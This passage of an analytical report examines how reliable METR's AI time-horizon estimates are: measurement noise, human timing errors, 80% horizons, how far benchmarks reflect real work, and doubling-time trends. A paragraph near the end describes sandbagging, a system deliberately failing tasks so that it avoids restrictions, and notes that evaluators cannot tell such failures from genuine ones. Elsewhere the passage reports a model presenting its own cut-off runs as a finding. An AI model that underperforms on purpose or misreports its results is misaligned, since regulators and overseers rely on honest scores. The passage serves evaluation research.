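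2. Add extra noise of the same kind. Its amount is λ, where λ = 1 means as much variance again as the data already contain. Create 200 altered datasets for each value of λ.
3. Fit the success curve to every altered dataset, and divide each new horizon by the original one.
4. Fit the formula e^(cλ) to these ratios, which gives a value for c.
5. Set λ to −1, which stands for data without noise. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by e^(−c).

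For Opus 4.6 and METR's logistic curve, c is about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would typically raise the horizon by 57%. Removing the noise would lower it by 36%, from 12 hours to about 7.6.

The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours for four of the curves. The corrected values are Barry's, and most of the uncorrected values follow from the percentage changes in the note.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected |
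|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

On the full suite, the correction reduces the gap between the four curves' highest and lowest estimates from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.15. The shared-slope estimate barely moves, probably because the other systems' results keep the slope from flattening. These changes are evidence that noisy human times account for much of the disagreement between curves, and for part of the unusually flat slope of Opus 4.6.

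The correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend into a region with no data and depends on getting the amount and form of noise right. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. If the existing errors had an effect anywhere in that range, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours. With LOESS, a smoothing method that assumes no particular curve, some fits to the noisier data never crossed 50%. Barry concludes only that noise could be inflating the Opus 4.6 estimate enough to justify cutting it by 25–40%, and is unsure even of that.

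The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The newest systems are the most exposed to error because their horizons depend on the longest tasks, and METR has timed few of those.

### Errors that all the human times share

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors in separate tasks partly average out. But a wider interval does not correct the upward bias that Barry tried to remove.

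Errors in the same direction on every task don't average out. If every recorded time doubled, every horizon would double too. ErnestScribbler considered a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people, and it moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Barry's figures imply nearly the same spread between people, since e^0.78 is about 2.2. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's contractors, as a group, were that much slower or faster than the people one has in mind, but nobody has shown that they are.

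METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which is one possible source of shared error. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.4 hours. The third person would have needed more than six hours, but even counting that attempt as exactly six raises the mean to 3.3. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%. If the same percentages apply to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours.

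METR acknowledged in January 2026 that survival analysis, the usual method for data with unfinished attempts, would increase its estimates of task length. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also add about 25%.

In the other direction, METR believes that its human times are probably too long for experts, because its contractors know much less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The horizon would be shorter than the published one if it were measured in the hours of an employer's experienced staff. These choices are partly a matter of definition, so even if METR timed many more people, it would still have to decide whose hours to count.

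If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Horizons for the best systems would then be too low relative to those for weaker systems. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. This variation makes little difference to the horizon at 50% success, but may matter a lot at 80%. Moss (2026) argued on these grounds in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

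Moss distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the task length at which the system would pass 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

Suppose a system with a slope of β = 1 has an 80% chance of completing an average one-hour task. Suppose also that half of all one-hour tasks are as hard for it as average six-minute tasks, and the other half are as hard as average ten-hour tasks. The formula gives it a 98% chance on the easy half and 29% on the hard half, or 63% overall. Success on the easy half can exceed 80% by at most 20 points, while success on the hard half can fall much further below it. The system would pass 80% of randomly chosen tasks only if they were about a quarter as long. At 50% success the gains and losses are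 equal, so the horizon for average tasks is the same as the horizon for randomly chosen tasks.

Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values and gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of about 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of roughly 15 minutes. Moss believed that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon, whereas people who delegate work to an AI need the marginal one.

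Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, so failures on those tasks lower the curve. It never calculates an average difficulty for each length, which the typical horizon would require. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but also doubted that it was marginal.

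A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and also calculated marginal horizons. For recent leading systems, these were about twice as long as METR's 80% horizons, though mostly within the range of uncertainty. Barry's SIMEX correction also raises the 80% horizon, but by much less. With the logistic curve, the horizon for Opus 4.6 rises 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

Moss and Barry treat errors in the human times differently. Moss takes each recorded time as correct. If a task recorded as 30 minutes really takes three hours, Moss's model treats it as an exceptionally hard 30-minute task, which widens the spread in difficulty and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry's correction attributes part of that spread to timing error and removes it. The statistician suspected that Moss's result was so low because the model included tasks with only estimated times when measuring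 the spread, and recalled hearing that only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time for tasks that had both. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap.

Which figure is more useful depends on what the user knows. If a manager is guessing that a job will take an hour, both the real differences in difficulty and the error in the guess matter, so some of the spread that Barry removes would still affect the result. If the manager knows from experience how long the job takes, only the real differences matter.

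These differences are large. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if human time were all that mattered, a system's repeated runs on a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%, because many tasks are consistently easy or consistently hard for a given system. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which also reanalyses METR's runs, warns that estimates based on repeated runs can be biased if the runs are correlated, if the human times contain errors, or if the tasks were filtered according to their outcomes.

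Even so, METR's 80% horizons seem unlikely to be ten times too long for the leading systems. Nguyen and Fithian's second model allows for varying difficulty and averages over it, as Moss recommends. For the strongest systems, its success curves are nearly the same as those of a plain logistic fit. If the horizons were overstated tenfold, the two sets of curves should be far apart. Moss is right that typical and marginal horizons differ, but METR's curve seems to include most of that effect already.

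### Do the corrected estimates stay inside the interval?

Barry's general conclusion for METR is reassuring because, although most of the reasonable changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, the new values stayed "within the (very wide) confidence intervals."

For Opus 4.6, the estimates stay inside the published interval when the changes are made separately. Cotra gives the lower end of that interval more exactly as 5.3 hours. The shared slope (8.4 hours), the noise correction (7.6 hours) and the private tasks (7.2 hours) all give estimates above that, and counting failed human attempts would give one well below the upper end of 66 hours. When Barry combined the noise correction with the private tasks, however, the four results ranged from about 5.2 to 5.6 hours. Two were slightly below the interval, and METR's logistic curve gave a value almost exactly at its lower end.

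An estimate can also easily stay inside an interval whose upper end is more than 12 times its lower end. The claim is weaker for older systems because their intervals are narrower. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some mid-range systems already fall outside the published intervals. The next table applies ErnestScribbler's hypothetical 2.3-fold error to three of the published estimates.

| System | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ 2.3 | Estimate × 2.3 |
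|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (TH1) | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 24 min | 2 h 9 min |
| GPT-5 (TH1.1) | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1 h 33 min | 8 h 12 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1) | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.2 h | 27.6 h |

A shared error of this size, in either direction, would move the estimates for the first two systems outside their intervals. For Opus 4.6, it could move the estimate just below the lower end of the interval but not above the upper end.

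A better test than whether a corrected estimate stays inside the old interval is how wide the interval would be if it included the other errors as well. Independent errors combine by adding their squares on a logarithmic scale. Suppose sampling error accounts for a factor of two in each direction, as it roughly does for GPT-5, and we are 95% sure that any shared error in the human times is less than a factor of 2.3. Then

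√((ln 2)² + (ln 2.3)²) ≈ 1.08

and e^1.08 is about 3. The range for GPT-5 would grow from roughly two to eight hours to roughly one to ten and a half. The 2.3 is a judgement, and with a limit of 1.5 the combined factor would be only 2.2.

Correcting a known bias instead means moving the whole interval. If Barry's noise correction is right, the interval for Opus 4.6 should be centred on about 7.6 hours. If the ratio between the estimate and its lower end stayed the same, the interval would begin at a little over three hours, well below the published 5.3. The upper end is harder to work out because it depends heavily on the slope, which the correction changes.

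Barry's note covered only the changes that were practical at the time. It did not account for failed human attempts or model difficulty for AI systems separately from human time. ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian, tried versions of these later in 2026, and both substantially changed some of the estimates. All this work concerns TH1 and TH1.1, and Barry's percentages may not apply to the longer tasks in TH2. Kinniment and colleagues published their own robustness checks with their November 2026 analysis.

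In the note, Barry ranks two sources of uncertainty above any choice in the analysis, including the choice of curve. They are the selection of tasks in the suite and the use of human time as a stand-in for how difficult a task is for an AI system.

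## Does the number measure the ability that matters?

The two sources of uncertainty that Barry ranks highest, the selection of tasks and the use of human time to measure difficulty, both concern construct validity. An evaluator can estimate a system's success rate on one collection of tasks very precisely and still know little about how it would do on another. For example, an insurer that wants an AI system to process claims by clicking through an old desktop program can learn little from even a very precise time horizon for software tasks.

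### Other kinds of work

METR has applied its method to other domains. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where the system works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. In a note for METR, one of the original authors attributes this partly to poor perception, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

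If the ratio for visual computer use also held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would fall to between 7 and 18 minutes on those tasks. METR measured the ratio on earlier systems, so the gap may have changed since. But the lower end of the published interval is a little less than half the estimate, so even a 40-fold drop would be far outside it.

For some work, a time horizon may not be a sensible measure. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly indicate how many hours a job takes. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, there is no particular length at which it drops to 50%. METR's author doesn't know why SWE-Lancer gave this result. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that help assess their construct validity, especially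 when someone proposes a new benchmark of this type or adds longer tasks to an old one.

There are large differences within software too. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary work. In later research, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A program can pass every automatic test and still be useless to a colleague who can't understand the code. Tasks that call for judgment seem harder still. When Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

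Like most benchmark developers, METR also mainly writes tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two, rather than sampling at random from real-world work. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but a METR author accepts that choosing tasks this way could still bias the comparison between them.

### Delegating a 12-hour job

A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an employer can hand over 12-hour jobs, most obviously because the system is expected to fail half of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out in *Where is my ten minute AGI* that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more. On METR's fitted curve, the 95% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about five minutes, although the data are too thin to take that figure literally.

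Even when some failures are acceptable, someone has to find them. Suppose a firm has ten 12-hour jobs, or 120 hours of work, and the system does five of them properly. An employee spends two hours checking each result and redoes the five bad ones from scratch. That takes 80 hours, so the firm saves a third of the work. If each check takes six hours, the total is 120 hours and the firm saves no time.

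For a similar reason, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. METR's author argues that a system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and that each failure will take more human labour to fix. To work out how much time a system saves, evaluators would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves.

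The employer's hours also differ from METR's, which are those of someone new to a project. Suppose an experienced employee does a job in 12 hours because she already knows the code and the customer. A newcomer might need a week. Because METR's scale is based on the newcomer's time, the job is well beyond a 12-hour horizon.

Many long jobs also involve other people. In the task suite behind the 12-hour estimate, the system never exchanges messages with a person as it works. METR's author says there is therefore no right answer to whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

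The horizon isn't an upper limit either. In one case from *MirrorCode*, an Epoch benchmark, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch believes this would take a human engineer weeks, according to a passage quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. An employer who relied on the 12-hour figure for that sort of job would underestimate the system.

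### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks that its own staff wanted done, without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

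The type of task seems to matter more than its length. Between the start of August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. That is a difference of 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two bands of human time. Some of the 54-point difference could be due to length if the monitoring tasks were shorter.

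These figures also have problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and that the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The human times are estimates. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, but the numbers still depend on judgments about success and length that could be systematically biased.

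The success rate also depends heavily on whether tasks completed with help count as successes. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention, so the success rate with help was more than twice the rate without it.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate rises if they learn what agents are good at, even when the models haven't changed, and it can stay flat while the models improve if researchers delegate harder tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better delegation could each explain the increase since March. The 46% is a rate for the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not for AI research as a whole. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment.

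### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks greatly exceed what AI systems can do in real research. He compares these horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google, in both cases at 80% success.

Naam estimates the benchmark horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to results from many benchmarks. He uses how ECI scores relate to METR's horizons for some models to estimate a horizon for another model from its ECI score. For the leading model on 1 September 2026, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam then divides this by the companies' internal horizons, which his ratios imply are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also makes the comparison with matched models, and with the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures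 Project in which AI systems soon automate their own development.

| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, matched models | 33 | 41 |
| ECI conversion, leading model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

OpenAI's published success rates make the 12-minute figure plausible. A logistic curve through the two October results, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, crosses 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is only a rough check because it is extrapolated well below the shortest tasks in those bands.

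Naam attributes the gap to how benchmarks are built. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours clear-cut problems over the messy ones found in real work, even in computer science. This explanation fits METR's own findings, but it may not account for a ratio of 33, let alone 133. Naam himself lists three objections.

ECI may not be the best measure for estimating a model's software horizon, because it covers more than software and models differ in what they are good at. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A conversion from the overall score would therefore give Astra the longer software horizon, even though it scored lower on software.

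Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If the leading model in September was Anthropic's, this would affect the ratios of 133 and 177, because the internal data come from companies that may have been using weaker models. The matched comparison avoids most of this problem, and its ratios are about four times smaller. Anthropic has not released comparable data. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but this percentage can't be converted into a time horizon. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

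The objection about impossible tasks could matter most. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as fixing a problem whose cause lies in a system the agent can't reach. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are like this. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, the 94% horizon is a tenth of the 80% horizon, so the impossible tasks could produce a tenfold gap. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

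Whether to exclude impossible tasks depends on what the score is for. A manager planning next month's work should count them, because some real requests will turn out to be impossible. A comparison of agents with people should leave them out, because a human researcher would fail at them too.

The 50% horizon is a better basis for comparison because impossible tasks affect it much less. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to pass 59% of the rest to reach 50% overall, which shortens the horizon by less than a factor of two. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week (40 hours), 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's results. This comparison doesn't use ECI, but it assumes that in October OpenAI's researchers were mostly using models about as strong as Astra.

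Other differences in measurement could explain part of the remaining gap. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that would take one of them two hours might take METR's contractors much longer. OpenAI also counts a task as unaided only if nobody steps in, and people may step in to change the request as well as to correct a mistake. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do unaided in real research, but his ratios mix that difference with several others, so they shouldn't be used to correct METR's figures.

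### Tests on an organisation's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

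A result that meets 65% of the criteria is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back such work from an employee. A score of 65% also does not mean that a model has done 65% of the work, since it may have met only the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. They generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's house style.

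Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which have the highest ECI scores. A top score on a capability index therefore did not mean that a model could replace an employee on these tasks.

However, AI can do some of Epoch's work that the test leaves out. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator removes each task once models can do it, scores on the remaining tasks will always understate how well models do the whole job.

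The Remote Labor Index uses a similar standard but covers a wider range of paid work, including architecture, video and audio. Human evaluators compare the system's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects acceptably when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the increase doesn't come from the models alone.

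### Errors with a known direction

It is often hard to tell whether a benchmark overstates or understates a system's ability to do a particular job, but the direction of three common errors is clear. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance lower the score, and training on similar tasks raises it.

Hong and colleagues encountered weak elicitation when they asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on how much text the models could write too low, which cut off 22% of the runs before they produced an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. If the cut-off runs would have succeeded as often as the rest, models with a true success rate of 70% would have scored about 55%. With 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval would be roughly 52% to 58%, which excludes the true value.

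METR adjusts the scaffold before testing a model and checks afterwards whether the text budget was large enough. When critics suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 might do better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, METR tried it and found no significant difference, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat*. This is some reassurance about that model, but the suite has so few long tasks that it could miss a fairly large effect.

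Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to prevent. A system might fail on purpose if, for example, it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Suppose a system with the same curve as Opus 4.6 and a true horizon of 12 hours deliberately fails one in five of the tasks it could pass. The task length at which it passes half of all tasks falls to about 5.1 hours, just below the published interval. METR's review for gamed scoring would catch false successes, but a deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one, and rerunning the tasks would reproduce it.

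One way training can raise the score is through contamination, where the test tasks or their solutions end up in the training data. Private tasks guard against this. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about seven hours on private tasks alone, and contamination is one possible reason.

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to those in the test, even if the test is private. For example, it can buy practice problems in cybersecurity and machine learning without seeing METR's. *How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies are already concentrating on these skills for reasons unrelated to METR, and that OpenAI has said so openly about its Codex models.

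A METR author describes the same difficulty from the evaluator's side. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. The training does improve ability on tasks of that kind, so the score is accurate for them, but it would be a mistake to assume that the model is equally capable elsewhere.

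### What a decision-maker can do about it

More programming tasks would narrow METR's interval without changing any of these errors. A system that is 40 times worse at visual computer use would still be 40 times worse however many programming tasks METR added. Anyone using a time horizon to make a decision should therefore ask how closely the tasks resemble the work in question before asking how wide the interval is.

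Which error matters more also depends on who is using the score. An employer considering replacing staff has most to lose from a score that is too high, so its main worry is that the system was trained on similar tasks. A regulator assessing whether a system is dangerous has more to fear from a score that is too low because of weak elicitation or sandbagging. The same 12-hour estimate could overstate how well the system would do the employer's work and understate the dangerous capabilities that concern the regulator.

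An employer can test the system on the employer's own jobs. If it tries the system on 50 typical jobs and accepts 15 of the results, the success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 43%. Even the top of that range is too low to hand over all such jobs without review, and no number of METR's tasks could have settled that. A regulator has no such simple option, because it can't wait to see how often a dangerous system succeeds in the real world.

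## Is the trend more reliable than the individual estimates?

METR's main answer to doubts about individual time horizons is that the doubling time, which is how long it takes for the best systems' horizon to double, matters more. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, writes in a note for METR that the two most important results were the long-run trend of doubling every six to seven months and the extrapolation that systems would reach a horizon of 167 hours (a month of work) in 2030.

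### Why a slope is easier to estimate

Suppose the best system of 2019 has a horizon of two seconds, and the best system six years later has a horizon of one hour. That is an 1,800-fold increase, or log₂ 1,800 ≈ 10.8 doublings, one every 6.7 months. The doubling time would be 6.1 months (11.8 doublings) if the later system's true horizon were two hours, and 7.3 months if it were half an hour. A twofold error in the later system's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by only about 10%.

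The same error changes the estimated doubling time far more over a short period. If horizons rise from one hour to eight within a year, they double three times, or once every four months. If the eight-hour estimate should have been four hours or 16, the doubling time would be six months or three, respectively.

Using more than two systems helps in both cases. When the errors are independent, the standard error of a fitted slope is

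σ / (s × √n)

where σ is the typical error of one estimate, measured in doublings, s is the standard deviation of the release dates, and n is the number of systems. An estimate that is within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time has a σ of about 0.5. With 12 such systems spread evenly over the six years, the 95% interval for the slope is about 8% either way. With the same 12 systems squeezed into the single year, it is about 30%.

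METR's published intervals are wider than this, because the errors are not independent and actual progress from one system to the next was uneven. But the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is known much more precisely than any recent system's time horizon. METR estimates it at 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223.

Kwa applies the same reasoning to the oldest systems, arguing that it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. In the two-system example, that range would change the doubling time from 5.6 to 7.0 months, but with a dozen systems in between, the trend line barely moves.

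### Errors that change the slope

An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor moves every point on a logarithmic chart by the same distance, so the slope doesn't change. The shared 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would therefore change every published horizon but not the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks, and the overestimate grows steadily until tasks 10,000 times as long are recorded at twice their true length. A true increase of 13.3 doublings then looks like 14.3, so the measured doubling time is 7% too short. Kwa considers this kind of error harmless for the long-run trend because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths.

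Systematic errors in task times are a bigger problem for estimates of recent growth. Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR systematically misjudges how long those tasks take, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Published horizon estimates rose from 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every 3.4 months. Barry's noise correction lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate to about 7.6 hours and hardly affects systems as early as GPT-5, so the doubling time over those six months becomes 5.5 months. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows that an error in the longest tasks can produce much of an apparent acceleration.

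The regularisation mistake also made the trend too steep, because METR says that correcting it lowered recent horizons by more than earlier ones. The largest cut, 20%, is about a third of a doubling. That is small compared with the roughly 11 doublings since 2019, but it is about a tenth of a year's growth at recent rates. METR published its January 2026 doubling times before it found the mistake, so those for short periods were probably a little too short.

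### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When it released TH1.1 in January 2026, METR calculated doubling times for three periods on both suites:

| Systems included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

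The drop from 196 to 109 days within the TH1 column comes entirely from the choice of period, since the tasks are the same and the later period leaves out the slower years. METR gives no interval for either of the figures that cover 2024 onward, although these are the least certain because they cover the shortest period.

The differences between the two columns come mostly from the new tasks. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems, so the columns cover slightly different sets of systems. The two figures since 2019 agree closely partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and never ran them on the new suite.

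The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time because they lowered the estimated horizons of older systems and raised those of newer ones. GPT-5 was released 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Between these two systems, the doubling time is 5.2 months on TH1 and 3.6 months on TH1.1, even though neither system had changed. The estimates for these two systems changed the most, so this comparison exaggerates the effect on the whole trend.

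The next figure came with TH2 in November 2026. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slower than January's 89 days, but it is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the suite and the leading systems had both changed and Faisal gives neither an interval nor the period the figure covers. The new figure is also only 24% above the old one, and even for the longer period since 2023, the TH1.1 interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate.

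Faisal and Newsroom America both give the doubling time of the original chart as about four months. But METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months, and four is closer to what it later found for systems since 2023 or 2024. The pace therefore seems to have nearly doubled if 3.6 months is compared with seven, but hardly changed if it is compared with four.

Growth seems to have become faster than the original trend. The horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to a working week for GPT-6 Astra about 20 months later, which is 5.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If doublings had continued to take seven months, the best horizon in autumn 2026 would have been about seven hours. For the old pace to have continued, METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra would have to be nearly six times too high. An error that large is possible, because many of the long tasks have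 only estimated times, but none of the corrections tried so far has been nearly that large.

### How well the doubling time survives reanalysis

The best evidence that the trend is robust is ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizon estimates changed far more. The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test was that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks. If they did, horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

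Moss's Bayesian model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months for the systems on TH1.1, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Moss warns in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this interval is too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

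These reanalyses all use METR's tasks, so they cannot show whether other tasks would give the same trend. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, one of which is METR's time horizon. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can easily train on similar problems. Epoch suggests that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

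A critic of METR argues in Transformer, a publication about AI, that agreement between benchmarks proves little, because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. The objection is fair, since heavy training on checkable tasks would steepen all these trends together, no matter how many benchmarks were added.

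Data from real work would be a more independent check. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and practice is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. OpenAI's published success rates support this for the 80% horizon but less so for the 50% horizon. A logistic curve through the March rates for unaided work gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, compared with 2.2 hours for October, so the 50% horizon doubled every five months. Over the same period, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

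Each of these curves is based on two success rates, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. But agents at OpenAI seem to have become able to do much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and a single doubling time cannot describe both trends.

### Exponential, or faster?

A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which is a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. In its original study, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than growth by a constant number of hours per year or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings.

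Those comparisons don't rule out growth slightly faster than exponential. Moss fitted four curves to the TH1.1 results: an exponential, two that can grow faster than an exponential (a quadratic and a power law, both applied to the logarithm of the horizon), and one that levels off. All four predicted the results about equally well, but their forecasts differ a great deal. The table shows when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years under each curve, a level Moss connects with forecasts of fully automated coding.

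| Curve | Mean date | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches 125 years.

A small bend in the trend can produce such differences. Suppose growth accelerates at a constant rate, so that the doubling time falls from five months to 3.5 over two years. Halfway through, the horizon is only about 16% below a straight line drawn between the two ends on a log scale. That gap is too small to detect when each estimate may be wrong by a factor of two. If the acceleration continues for another two years, the horizon ends up about four times as long as the straight line predicts.

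Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the early years badly. He guessed that an exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full data, and they again predicted about equally well. None fit the early systems smoothly, because the trend has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The data do count against slower-than-exponential growth, because the power law could have shown it and did not.

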